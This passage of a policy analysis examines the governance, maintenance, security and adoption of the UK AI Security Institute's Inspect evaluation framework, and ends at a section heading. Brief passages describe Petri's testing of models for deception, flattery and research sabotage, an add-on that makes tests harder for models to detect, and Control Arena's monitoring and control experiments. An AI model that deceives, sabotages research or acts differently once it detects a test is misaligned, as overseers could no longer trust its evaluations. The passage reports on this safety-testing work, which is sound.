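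An author's repository has to meet four requirements:

- It lists Inspect among the software it needs.
- It marks each task with `@task`.
- It includes a `pyproject.toml` file, which standard Python tools use to install the project.
- It fixes the versions of outside material, such as datasets.

The separate submission guide from Inspect Evals omits the fourth requirement, although it is the most important one for reproducing old results. The register records the exact version of the author's code, which stays the same until somebody submits an update. But if that code downloads the latest copy of a dataset, the test can change without any change to the register.

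Automatic checks make sure the submitted file is valid, the code is public and the test's name isn't taken. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then assesses whether the tasks look runnable and match their descriptions. It also looks for malicious code, such as code that steals access keys or mines cryptocurrency. A maintainer can overrule Claude's objections but not the automatic checks.

### Stability against ease of use

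When many tests share one package, they also have to share supporting software. If one test needs an old version of a program and another needs a new one, users can't easily install both. Requiring an exact version for each test makes this conflict worse. In November 2026, one of the package's science tests still couldn't run on the two newest versions of Python that the maintainers supported, because of another program it needed.

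Separate installation largely removes the problem, because an update to one registered test can't break another. It is less convenient, though, because a user has to download each author's code and install what it needs before running the test. Somebody who wants 20 tests for a quick look at a new model may have to do this 20 times.

The change is therefore better suited to a research team that needs the same test to work for two years than to a newcomer who wants to try several benchmarks in an afternoon. The maintainers considered giving each test its own container, but thought this wasn't yet as easy to use. A large organisation could build such containers once and share them with its staff.

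Registered tests also carry a security risk because a test's own code runs outside the sandbox, so a malicious author could try to steal the tester's access keys without attacking the sandbox. Recording the exact version prevents the author from quietly adding such code later, but Claude could still miss malicious code in the version it reviews. Testers with valuable keys or private data should read the code first or run the whole program on an isolated machine.

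### Quality against openness

The old checks gave users more reason to trust a test, but they made contributing slow and took up the maintainers' time. Under the register, authors can share a test without passing a long review. Most quality checks will only provide information, and users will decide how much the results matter to them. The maintainers may later display a quality score or checklist and are considering minimum standards for entry.

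They cite Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes clusters (unrelated to Stanford's HELM), as a precedent. Helm's developers once kept everybody's installation packages in a single repository. When it became too large to maintain, they moved each package to its author's repository and listed the packages in a central catalogue called Artifact Hub.

The comparison is convincing for storage but weaker for quality. A broken installation package usually fails when someone tries to use it, so the user finds out, whereas a broken evaluation can finish normally and produce a score such as 62%. Users of a register therefore need more help telling good entries from bad ones than users of an ordinary software catalogue do.

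Users complained that they had to repeat the quality checks themselves. The register doesn't solve this problem either, and probably makes it worse for new tests. An author may list results with a test, but an update that changes only those results doesn't trigger another review by Claude, so a registered score is weaker evidence than one an independent maintainer has reproduced.

The maintainers still had good reason to change course, because three full-time staff couldn't thoroughly check a growing number of tests. The register should leave them more time to repair the 120 or so tests they already had. A sensible next step would be to check a few registered tests thoroughly, starting with those that governments use before a model's release, and label them clearly.

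### Generality Labs and the limit on code changes

Generality Labs, a London non-profit that builds tools for evaluating the risks of advanced AI, now maintains the collection, according to the 23 November package description for *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). The change may have resulted from a restructuring that Jay Bailey mentioned while Arcadia was still in charge. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* shows that Generality Labs has advertised for a senior product engineer in London to work on Inspect Evals, so it seems to be investing in the project.

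Some of the tests on the register now belong to people outside both organisations, which makes it even less safe to assume that the UK AI Security Institute's staff have checked every test. Users could easily make that assumption, because the package still lists the institute as its author and the code is still in the institute's GitHub account.

When the register opened, the maintainers still welcomed bug fixes from anyone. By late September 2026, the policy in *inspect-evals 0.22.0* allowed only contributors with advance approval to submit code changes. Everyone else could report a fault and upload a log demonstrating it.

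The maintainers may have wanted to limit the number of changes they had to review. Coding agents make it easy to produce a plausible fix, but somebody still has to check whether it changes what the test measures. The contribution guide already required people to review and test any AI-written code before submitting it. It also asked them to reply to human reviewers in their own words, because the maintainers didn't want to talk to an unlabelled AI.

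The maintainers use coding agents heavily themselves. AISI lists workflows in which agents diagnose a failing test and submit a fix, or search every evaluation for a particular kind of fault. These may replace some of the work that outsiders used to do. The drawback of the new policy is that a user who has already fixed a fault may have to wait for somebody else to make the same change.

A log is better evidence for the maintainers than a written complaint because it records exactly what the model and its tools did. But a log from a company's unreleased model may be confidential, so a tester could try to reproduce the fault with a public model and upload that log instead.

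## Who maintains the framework

Generality Labs or the test's author usually fixes faults in a single test. Faults in Inspect itself go to a separate group made up of people from the institute and Meridian Labs, the non-profit that JJ Allaire founded. The government controls the official version of the code, but a handful of people have written most of it. Neither the institute nor Meridian Labs seems to have published the terms on which they share the work.

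### What the government controls

The MIT licence lets anyone copy Inspect and develop their own version. Controlling Inspect therefore means controlling the official version, which depends on the code repository, the package name on PyPI and the documentation website. The repository is in a government account, and a catalogue of public-sector code lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The account's administrators decide who may accept changes, so the government could quickly remove every outside maintainer. The website uses the institute's domain, and the package listing names the UK AI Security Institute as the author.

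It is hard to find out who holds these rights. In late summer 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed two accounts that could upload new versions to PyPI. Its record of the repository from the same period shows a licence and a changelog, but no governance document, security policy, contributor guide or list of who reviews which parts of the code. A later copy of the repository's page lists a contributor guide, and the developers may have added the other documents since. A missing security policy would matter most, because the government told teams in its May 2026 guidance to give people a contact for reporting flaws.

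Testers read their logs in a web viewer, an important part of the package that comes from outside the government's account. Its source code is in a repository belonging to Meridian, according to *Package system files*, a set of notes by programmers who reuse the viewer in an R package. The programmers found that somebody who opened one log while another was loading could see the wrong log's contents, though only in a file format that Inspect no longer uses by default. They fixed their own copy and planned to repeat the fix with each new version until the original improved. Inspect's repository links to one exact version of the viewer's code, so a change by Meridian reaches Inspect's users only after somebody updates the link.

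### What is known about Meridian Labs

Before Inspect, Allaire founded RStudio (now Posit), which makes programming tools for data analysis. He built Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute, according to Husain. He was still on its technical staff in November 2024, but by June 2026 the institute was introducing him as Meridian's founder. Meridian doesn't appear to have published its founding date, but it probably existed by September 2025, when the first version of Scout came out. An older edition of the institute's documentation lists the institute as Inspect's only creator, while the current edition lists both the institute and Meridian as its developers.

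There is no public list of Meridian's funders. The £717,807 Open Philanthropy grant recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Meridian — Operating Costs* went to a shared workspace in Cambridge with a similar name, not to Meridian.

The institute and Meridian don't seem to have published a contract or any other agreement. The institute advertises some contracts on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, including one worth £5 million for research and evaluations, but a small contract or a grant might not appear there. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the institute pays Meridian, what Meridian has promised to do, or how much notice it would have to give before stopping work.

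### Who makes which tool

Of the 26 extensions on AISI's official list, five come from the institute, nine from Meridian and 12 from other organisations and individual programmers.

| Purpose | The institute | Meridian Labs | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Kubernetes, Proxmox, Amazon EC2 | Daytona, Modal | Podman, Vagrant, Policy Sandbox |
| Analysing results | None | Scout, Viz | Docent, Lunette, CJE, links to MLflow and Weights & Biases |
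| Building tests and experiments | Inspect Cyber, Control Arena | Petri, Petri Bloom, Inspect SWE | Linux Arena |
| Running and writing tests | None | Flow, the VS Code extension | Hawk, Evaljobs, a cost calculator |

The institute has concentrated on isolating agents and testing for dangerous behaviour. Its Control Arena, for example, is for experiments in monitoring and controlling AI systems. Meridian makes more of the everyday tools, such as Viz for charts and Flow for running large numbers of tests. The list leaves out the institute's own Transect.

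The name on a tool doesn't always identify who maintains it. The extension for VS Code, a popular code editor, carries the institute's name, but the code is Meridian's. NIST, which houses CAISI and whose staff advised on Scout's design, describes Scout as the institute's work with Meridian, but the package page, Meridian Labs' *Transcript Analysis for AI Agents*, names only Meridian as the author. The repository is the better guide to where to report a bug, and Scout's belongs to Meridian.

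### How few people do most of the work

Inspect had more than 50 contributors in November 2024, according to Allaire, and more than 240 by June 2026. These totals make the project look less dependent on a few people than it is. Anyone who wants to change the code submits a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or reject. By late summer 2025, 155 accounts had opened 1,613 pull requests, as Ecosyste.ms recorded:

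| Account | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allaire (two accounts) | 655 | 41% |
| dragonstyle | 345 | 21% |
| epatey | 75 | 5% |
| Everyone else, including an automatic updater | 538 | 33% |

Two people opened 62% of the pull requests. Contributors outside the 15 most active accounts averaged about two each. Apart from Allaire's, the busiest accounts with the initials of the institute or its department in their names opened only about 8%, although other institute engineers may have used personal accounts. These shares are only a rough measure of who did the work, because a pull request can be a corrected typo or a thousand lines of new code, and they may have changed since.

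The maintainers closed pull requests in about a day on average and had accepted three quarters of all those submitted. There was only one comment for every three pull requests, which suggests that the maintainers merged most changes without much public discussion, though this count may leave out comments on individual lines of code.

The workload has grown a lot since then. GitHub, which hosts the repository, numbers bug reports and pull requests in one sequence, which had reached about 2,100 in late summer 2025. By the end of October 2026 it had passed 6,200, according to the AI Security Institute's changelog. Coding agents probably explain part of the increase, because they make it easy to propose a change. Releases have also become more frequent, from one every four days in Inspect's first year to one every three days in its second. Between 20 May and 31 October 2026 the developers went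 through 63 version numbers, or one every 2.6 days.

Changes at other companies account for some of this pace. Over eight days in October 2026, the developers repaired connections to Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI that had broken after those companies changed their services or software. In *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that Inspect's connections to outside agents need continuous maintenance as the agents change. Although they were presenting a rival system, the changelog supports their complaint. If Inspect's maintainers stopped work, people could keep using the old version, but its connections to new models would probably start failing within weeks.

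### A contributor on small grants

Some of this work is precariously funded. Anthony Duong, a programmer, planned to work on Inspect for two months and stayed for seven. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave him $10,000 grants for the first two months, though Duong had said that replacing an industry salary would take about $15,000 a month. By the time he asked for a third grant, he had worked unpaid for five months.

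Maintainers accepted 56 of his changes across four Inspect projects, half of them in the framework itself. He built the feature that lets a reviewer correct a score in a log, and another that renews access keys. Meridian based its package for Harbor tasks on his code, and its Modal sandbox on a package he had written independently. Two months' funding produced work that Meridian now offers to everyone. He couldn't have continued like that indefinitely, and paying someone like him properly would be a very small expense for a government compared with losing his contributions.

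### Why Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian

Petri is an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 to test models for tendencies such as deception and flattery. An auditor model simulates situations for the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcripts for bad behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

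On 7 May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian. It said this would keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that people across the industry would see the results as "neutral and credible". At the same time it released a third version, which lets users change the auditor and the model under test separately. An add-on called Dish runs tests with a model's real instructions and software, which makes it harder for the model to detect the test.

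Anthropic's reason for the transfer is good. A company that tests its own models with its own tool has an obvious conflict of interest, and rivals would be reluctant to adopt that tool. But the transfer solves only part of the problem, because Anthropic still chooses how to run Petri on its own models and which results to publish. Anthropic compared the transfer to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data, to the Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation is a large membership organisation with published rules. Meridian might be just as independent, but outsiders can't check this without knowing who funds it, and Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether any money came with Petri.

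Anthropic also described Petri as joining Inspect and Scout at Meridian, and IT Brief New Zealand reported that Meridian already hosted Inspect. This is misleading because the official copy of Inspect is still in the government's account.

Meridian now maintains a company's tool and helps the UK AI Security Institute develop Inspect. The same engineers can make the two tools work together, and the government and the company can examine results in the same format. But both now depend on one non-profit. If Meridian lost its funding, the institute would lose both its help with Inspect and the maintainer of a test the institute relies on.

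### Three ways to look after public code

A public body that has released a tool like Inspect can maintain it with its own staff, give it to a foundation, or rely on a contractor or non-profit. Each choice carries some risk of capture, in which the maintainer starts to put the interests of its funders or suppliers ahead of the public's.

| Risk | Own staff | Foundation | Contractor or non-profit |
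|---|---|---|---|
| Budget cuts | One spending decision can end the work | Companies can withdraw the engineers they pay for | Work may stop when the contract or grant ends |
| Capture | Ministers can change the priorities or close the code | Companies that supply most of the engineers can steer the project | Other clients and donors may get favours |
| Loss of key staff | Public pay makes specialists hard to replace | Several organisations usually know the code | The public body may no longer understand its own tool |
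| Tampering | Few accounts to protect, but few reviewers | More reviewers, but more accounts to protect | Safety depends partly on somebody else's security |

The institute could maintain Inspect with its own staff, as the NSA does with Ghidra, but it may struggle to pay for this because the money would come from the same budget that fell short for Inspect Evals in 2025.

Foundations mainly provide rules, legal help and a neutral owner. They are good at sharing control, as Accumulo's move to Apache showed. Moving Inspect to one would reassure companies and foreign governments that distrust Britain, but it wouldn't by itself provide another maintainer like Allaire. Inspect would first need several organisations willing to pay for maintainers. Apollo Research promised in 2024 to contribute features, and METR also contributes code, so there are at least two candidates.

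The greatest benefit of the arrangement with Meridian may be that it has kept Allaire working on Inspect after he left the institute's staff. The risk of capture is harder to judge. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about the independence of outside evaluators as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators also face political attacks over their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. Meridian's position is less sensitive when it maintains tools, because users can read the code and run the tests themselves. But it could still favour a donor in ways the code would not show, for instance by repairing the connection to the donor's model in a day and leaving a rival's broken for weeks.

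Tampering could do more immediate damage. An attacker who took over a maintainer's account could publish a version of Inspect that steals testers' access keys. Many users would install it without suspicion, because new versions appear several times a week. An attacker could also slightly change how a scorer treats refusals, which would be harder to notice.

Meridian Labs partly protects Scout by publishing the package with a signed record of the repository and exact code version that produced it, so users can detect a file built elsewhere. The record doesn't help if a maintainer has already accepted malicious code into the repository. To catch that, a second person needs to read each change carefully, which is difficult when two people write most of the code and a typical proposal closes within a day.

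The institute would probably do best to keep the repository and package name, and pay Meridian under a published agreement. The agreement should set a notice period, disclose Meridian's other large funders and name the people who can approve changes. The institute also needs engineers of its own who know the code well enough to take over. It could check this by having them produce one release a year without Meridian's help.

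## Who uses Inspect and how well that is known

If the institute and Meridian stopped work on Inspect, the damage would depend on who relies on it. Nobody has a full list of users because they don't have to register. Amanda Brock measures success by the number of companies committed to the platform, and it is still hard to judge how well Inspect has done on that basis.

The public evidence varies a lot in quality. An organisation's explanation of why it gave up its own software is very good evidence, because switching took time and the organisation has publicly attached its name to the decision. Download counts are much weaker evidence. The table is ordered from strongest to weakest.

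| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation's own account of switching | That it chose Inspect, why, and what it gave up | Whether it still uses Inspect years later |
| Inspect named in a published method | That Inspect ran a particular test | Whether the organisation uses it for anything else |
| The institute's statements about other users | That the institute believes they use it | How much they use it and what they think of it |
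| A company's test rewritten for Inspect | That other people can run the test in Inspect | Whether the company itself uses Inspect |
| Downloads, stars and citations | Whether interest is growing | Who the users are and what they do |

### Apollo Research's three-month trial

In November 2024, Apollo Research announced that it would retire its own framework and write all new tests in Inspect. Its engineers had developed the old framework over about a year to suit their own tests, and had run tens of thousands of test items through it. They then spent three months building and running tests in Inspect before the announcement.

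Apollo Research published its arguments for and against using Inspect. It had found rewriting its tests in whichever framework a partner used "quite painful", and it hoped Inspect would become the usual format for sharing them. A common framework would also make it easier to compare methods and code with other teams. Apollo argued that everybody needed secure sandboxes and a way to run large tests, so it made sense to build them once. It also believed in open-source tools.

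The arguments against switching to Inspect were mostly about control. Apollo would have less say over design decisions, such as how strictly the code checks data types. A general framework would be more complicated than one built for a single team, and so perhaps harder to debug. New features might take longer because outside maintainers would set the priorities. Converting the old tests could take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

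Apollo was sceptical at first, but the trial resolved most of its objections. Its engineers ran into various problems with Inspect, but none serious enough to rule it out. They also gained features their own framework lacked, including web browsing tools and the approval mode, though they didn't need all of these yet. The developers impressed them most, because Allaire's team often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and added many requested features by the next morning.

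That speed was a good reason for Apollo to switch, but other organisations can't count on the same treatment. Apollo was a heavy user with needs close to the institute's own, and it arrived when the project was much smaller. Apollo also expected the team to maintain Inspect "for at least a few years". Two years later that expectation has held up, although Allaire has left the institute's staff.

Apollo called Inspect the obvious candidate for a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. Apollo openly encouraged others to adopt Inspect and stood to benefit if they did. Its post is excellent evidence of its own decision, but that interest makes it weaker evidence for its remark that Inspect was already the default framework for many independent researchers.

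Retelling this story in June 2026, the AI Security Institute wrote that Apollo had cited "features which would take us months to build ourselves", specifically secure sandboxes and tools for interpretability (studying what happens inside a model). Apollo had given these as examples of features it expected Inspect to add. The mistake is small and probably innocent, but it presents expected features as existing ones, which is a good reason to check the user's own account when there is one.

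### METR's move from Vivaria

METR built its own tool, Vivaria, in 2023. Researchers could use it to start a test environment, run an agent in it, read everything the agent did and comment on important moments. A notice on METR's *Vivaria* website now recommends Inspect for new projects. The recommendation is probably sincere, since it sends METR's own users to another organisation's software. Vivaria still works and its code is still public, but METR is winding down development of new features.

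METR doesn't explain its reasons in the notice, but it later published a direct comparison of the two tools. METR is best known for measuring models' time horizons. A time horizon is how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved these measurements to Inspect and enlarged its task set from 170 to 228. Changing both at once could have made it impossible to tell why a score had changed, so METR also ran five models on the old tasks in both frameworks.

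| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

Some of these differences look large, but the estimates are very uncertain. The interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Inspect runs from 71 to 437 minutes. METR therefore also compared each model's results in Inspect and Vivaria task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. METR's explanation is that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold (the prompts and agent program around the model) and that Vivaria's scaffold happened to suit them slightly better.

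Models did better in Vivaria on 51 tasks and better in Inspect on 31. Only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce among 82. METR then ran three models on the new tasks in both frameworks and found hardly any difference. For example, o3's horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect, so its earlier disadvantage in Inspect had disappeared.

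The comparison is reassuring for anyone who wants to change software without disrupting a long series of results. METR's new estimates put the doubling time of the horizon since 2023 at 131 days instead of 165, and without the comparison a sceptic could have blamed the new software for the difference. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and random variation, and a fairly small share to the change of software.

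METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models when it switched frameworks, partly because companies had withdrawn some and partly because very old ones, such as GPT-2, would have needed a substantially different agent program. It had tested two of the 14 on the new tasks in Vivaria before their maker withdrew them. The published trend therefore still contains some results from the old software. A team planning a similar switch would benefit from running both frameworks while the older models are still available.

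METR also built a new platform, Hawk, on top of Inspect. According to METR's *Hawk* package page, a tester writes a settings file that lists the tasks, agents and models. Hawk then creates isolated containers on a cluster, manages access keys, collects logs in a database and displays the results on a website. It can also run Scout's scanners on finished transcripts. METR was still developing Hawk in October 2026, when it released version 3.7.2.

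Vivaria, METR's old tool, also had a results database and a website, so METR seems to have replaced its core with Inspect and then rebuilt some of the other features around it. Adopting Inspect meant METR no longer had to maintain a framework alone, but its large testing operation still needed its own engineers. In the institute's June 2026 announcement, Mischa Spiegelmock of METR's technical staff called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. A quotation in another organization's announcement is normally weak evidence, but METR's own software and published results support this one.

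### CAISI and other government users

CAISI's use of Inspect is well documented because CAISI describes its methods when it publishes results. In May 2026 it judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026). It ran the agent tests behind this judgement with Inspect's built-in `react` agent, and controlled the agent set-up and token budgets so that the models' scores would be comparable. The American government therefore relied partly on British government software to measure the gap between American and Chinese AI.

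Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) described three uses of Inspect. CAISI again used the built-in agent for agent tests. It ran the Inspect catalogue's version of FrontierScience, a set of difficult science questions from OpenAI. It also rewrote ExploitBench for Inspect and adjusted Inspect's agent to match the official version closely. In this test, a model has to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code.

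Two governments could both use Inspect and still score the same model differently if they set up their tests differently. CAISI warns that its results on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thinks the likely causes are differences in instructions, agent design and token budgets.

The evidence that CAISI took its version of Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, from Inspect Evals is more indirect. Michael Schmatz, who works on cyber evaluations at the institute, wrote in Arcadia Impact's 2025 funding appeal that CAISI had based its implementation on the one in the collection. He gave this as proof that the collection was "internationally influential", and the appeal was meant to raise money, so confirmation from CAISI would be better. But his claim is quite believable, because he was in a good position to know and two CAISI employees had sent Arcadia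 detailed feedback on the collection.

Sharing a test can also mean sharing its faults. NIST describes how agents found a Cybench answer that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file. If the collection's version contained that mistake, other users' scores could also have been too high.

The AI Security Institute said in August 2025 that it had helped CAISI, METR and Apollo adopt the institute's sandboxes. CAISI's 2026 reports support the broader claim that CAISI uses Inspect, but they describe the agent and its budget rather than the sandbox. METR's Hawk uses Kubernetes, which is consistent with the institute's account but doesn't prove that METR uses the institute's plugin.

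In June 2026 the institute also said that "other government institutions" had adopted both Inspect and the sandboxes, but it didn't name them. The phrase could mean two departments in London or ten foreign institutes. Without names, outsiders can't check the claim or ask the users what they think, though a security agency might have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Membership of the international testing network is poor evidence that an institute uses Inspect, because an institute could contribute translations or expert advice to a joint exercise while another ran the software. The network's members published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later one. The paper analyses 29 records, each covering one institute's part in one exercise, which note who designed the tests and whether and how the institute ran the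 models.

### What AI companies disclose

The clearest disclosure comes from xAI, the company behind the Grok models. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 solved 43% of the Cybench challenges without hints, and names Inspect as the framework that ran them. xAI didn't give the version of Inspect or the limits on the agent.

xAI's later *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 53% for the newer model on the same test and repeats the 43% for Grok 4, but doesn't name the framework. The company probably used a similar set-up for both, since it put the two figures side by side. But the ten-point gap amounts to about four challenges, and METR's results show that a different scaffold can shift a model's score, so a change in set-up could explain some of the gap.

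xAI seems to have stopped using Cybench by August 2026, as the cyber section of its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists four other tests. For coding and office work, xAI names different harnesses, including its own Grok Build and one from the coding company Cursor, and outside companies ran many of the tests. The firm evidence that xAI has used Inspect therefore covers one test of a model from 2025.

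Both the 2025 card and the April 2026 card also include results on AgentHarm, which the institute's researchers helped create. This shows that xAI found one of the institute's tests useful, but the test is public and xAI could have run it with software other than Inspect.

Anthropic's use of Inspect is easy to overlook because it came through Petri, a tool Anthropic uses to assess its new Claude models. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported at Petri's launch in October 2025 that Anthropic had based it on Inspect. This is good evidence that Anthropic has relied on Inspect's code when judging how its models behave, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic also uses Inspect for other work, such as testing hacking ability.

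In its April 2026 card, xAI said it had built an internal auditing tool from Petri 2.0, which a rival company had built on Inspect. xAI's tool therefore probably includes parts of the British government's framework, although xAI could have replaced them. The institute is also directly involved in the current version of Petri. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes that version as a collaboration between Meridian and the institute's red team, the staff who look for weaknesses by attacking systems.

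Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* contains 13 capture-the-flag challenges that Google DeepMind originally published for its own research, on subjects such as password cracking and website flaws. Anyone can now run them in Inspect, which is useful to outside testers. But this doesn't show whether Google DeepMind's own staff use Inspect, because anyone can rewrite a published test for it. Similarly, CAISI ran the Inspect version of OpenAI's FrontierScience questions, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI itself uses Inspect.

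A company's silence about Inspect isn't evidence that it doesn't use it, because it could run thousands of private tests in Inspect every day without publishing one in Inspect's format or mentioning Inspect in a model card. Companies that use Inspect could easily give the version number and agent settings next to each score. Outsiders could then try to repeat the test, which is more useful than knowing that the company uses Inspect.

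### Researchers and toolmakers

Academic researchers usually name their software, so their use of Inspect is easier to find. For example, the evaluation toolkits EvalSense and BenchMarker both run on Inspect. Balepur and colleagues, who built BenchMarker, say they chose Inspect partly to encourage others to use it. They also report that AstaBench, a benchmark for agents that assist with scientific research, uses it.

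Some newer projects build on Inspect to do things it doesn't do itself. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for deciding, before a company deploys an AI agent, how much human oversight the agent needs. Inspect runs the agent and records what happens, and the method uses those records to estimate how reliable the agent is, how much it costs and how often a person has to step in. The software can also take tasks written for Harbor, Inspect's strongest rival, using Meridian's adapter.

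*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes a series of agent tests in Inspect, in which the agent can read files, write files and run Python code for up to ten turns. The researchers combined Inspect with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building programs around language models. They praised Inspect's support for repeatable tests but called the framework "not yet a universal standard in the field". Their judgment is more believable than most because they had no obvious reason to play down a tool they had chosen.

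Researchers have also studied the shared collection itself. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) audited a frozen version of Inspect Evals to determine whether somebody could reproduce a claim from the tests. This is harder than getting the code to run, because a program can run even when only a maintainer knows the rules for handling missing answers or choosing which results to report. The audit suggests that researchers consider the collection important enough to examine, but it isn't evidence that they use it to test models.

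These examples show that Inspect is used for a wide range of research. They can't show how common it is, because a search for papers that mention Inspect misses all the papers that don't. Drawing a random sample of recent papers on testing agents and recording the framework each one used would be far more informative than another list of users. If 12 out of 100 used Inspect, its true share would probably be between 7% and 20%.

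### Stars, downloads and citations

On 29 August 2025, ecosyste.ms recorded 1,281 stars and 286 forks for Inspect's GitHub repository. A star is a one-click bookmark, and the person who leaves it may never install the software. A fork is a separate copy of the code, which people often make to propose a change. Forks show a bit more commitment than stars, but many people make one and then do nothing with it.

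Those counts are also more than a year old, and the project has become much busier since then, so they shouldn't be cited as current in a 2026 budget request. Anyone who needs a current figure can find it on the repository's front page, and should note the date.

Download counts measure how often computers fetch a file, so their larger numbers are weaker evidence of use than they look. Many software teams have an automatic system that reinstalls everything whenever a programmer changes the code. A team that makes 200 changes a day could download Inspect about 4,000 times in 20 working days, all for one project. Inspect's developers also release a new version every few days, which prompts another round of downloads. People who install Inspect Evals usually get the framework automatically, so they count as users of both.

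Download counts can also understate use, because a large company may download each version once and distribute it to hundreds of engineers from an internal server. Inspect's most important users could therefore add far less to the count than a student's badly configured project. A steady rise over a year or more would still be a fair sign of growing interest, provided the developers had not changed how often they release new versions.

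Citation counts have a similar problem, because they treat papers that use Inspect the same as papers that study or criticise it. *READY or Not* cites Inspect because its software runs on the framework, the audit of Inspect Evals because the framework was its subject, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues because they criticise it and offer a replacement.

The institute could improve on all these counts with little effort by keeping a public file where organisations add their own names and say what they use Inspect for, as many open-source projects do. If each entry had a date and the institute asked organisations to confirm their entries every year, the file could replace "other government institutions" with names that people can check. Some users would stay off the list for security or commercial reasons, so it would show only the minimum number of users.

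## Whether open tooling gains the state influence or costs it leverage

Even a complete list of Inspect's users wouldn't show what Britain gets from them. Britain may gain influence, in that other people choose to test models the way the institute does, as when an AI company writes its own tests in Inspect's format. Leverage is the ability to get something from another party because you hold something that party wants. The institute has leverage if a company lets it test an unreleased model because the company wants its help.

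Britain has more reason to worry about losing leverage than the United States or the European Union. The American government can put pressure on the leading AI companies because most of them are American, and the EU can set conditions for selling in its large market. Britain can do much less of either, so it depends more on being useful.

### The argument for influence

Allaire argued in 2024 that an open platform would influence how others test AI, and Amanda Brock hoped that Inspect would become the standard in practice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri made a more specific case in November 2026. They think Inspect could become the standard tool for public bodies, non-profits, AI developers and the firms that check AI systems for clients. New firms would save money, the institute would keep a role in shaping the field, and British firms would have an advantage. The argument has four steps:

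1. The institute gives away a good framework, and other testers adopt it.
2. They pick up its formats and habits along with the code.
3. Those habits become the normal way to test a model, and engineers everywhere learn them.
4. Britain gets something it wants, such as a say in international standards or more business for its firms.

Adoption is the best-supported step in the case for influence, since CAISI, METR and Apollo Research all run tests in Inspect. There is also some direct evidence that users take on Inspect's way of testing along with its code. ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI built *COMPL-AI*, a set of more than 20 tests that they matched to the technical parts of the EU's AI Act. The first version graded some multiple-choice tests by the model's internal scores for each option, as EleutherAI's harness can. After the team rebuilt the set on Inspect, the model had to write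 out its answer instead. The team warns that scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, even on the same benchmark.

A British framework therefore helped change how a European team measures models, apparently without anyone in London having to persuade them. But the influence is over technique, and it's hard to think of a British interest that depends on whether researchers in Zurich use a model's internal scores or its written answers.

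The institute also spreads its format by paying suppliers to use it. In January 2025 it awarded a contract to design a simulated company network for testing how well AI systems can hack. The notice on Contracts Finder (2025), a government website, required the design to be "compatible with our platform, Inspect". The supplier also had to provide a solution and an automatic grader for every task, and results from human testers. Public code made this easier because bidders could study Inspect before they applied. Still, the institute could have sent a private framework to the winner, so some of this influence comes from its budget.

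The claim that British firms will benefit is weaker. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect these firms to be able to hire workers who already know Inspect and to have chances to work with the team that improves it. But foreign firms can download the same code, and their staff can learn it just as well. Any British advantage has to come from being close to the developers, and Allaire now works at Meridian Labs rather than the institute.

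Cavanaugh and Camilleri also write that 10 other countries have set up bodies like the institute, often with British help. Inspect probably had little to do with their creation, because the international network of such bodies began in November 2024, only six months after Inspect's release, but it could do more to help them grow. The AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart in May 2026, published the Engineering Playbook in June and issued a joint statement with Germany twelve days later. Engineers who build a new institute from British plans will probably ask their British colleagues for help when something breaks, and that regular contact may benefit Britain more than the software does.

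Open code can also outlast a change of policy, since a future minister couldn't recall the copies people already have. But if the government stopped supporting Inspect, users would turn to whoever still maintained it, and the influence would pass to Meridian Labs or perhaps to an AI company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that Inspect would need sustained government support to become the industry standard.

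The weakest step in the argument is from other people using Inspect to Britain getting something in return. CAISI uses Inspect, but in September 2026 the White House still asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until the US government had tested them. The officials who made the request may not have known that CAISI used Inspect, and knowing would have given them little reason to change their minds, since users of a free tool don't owe its maker anything.

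### The argument that publication cost leverage

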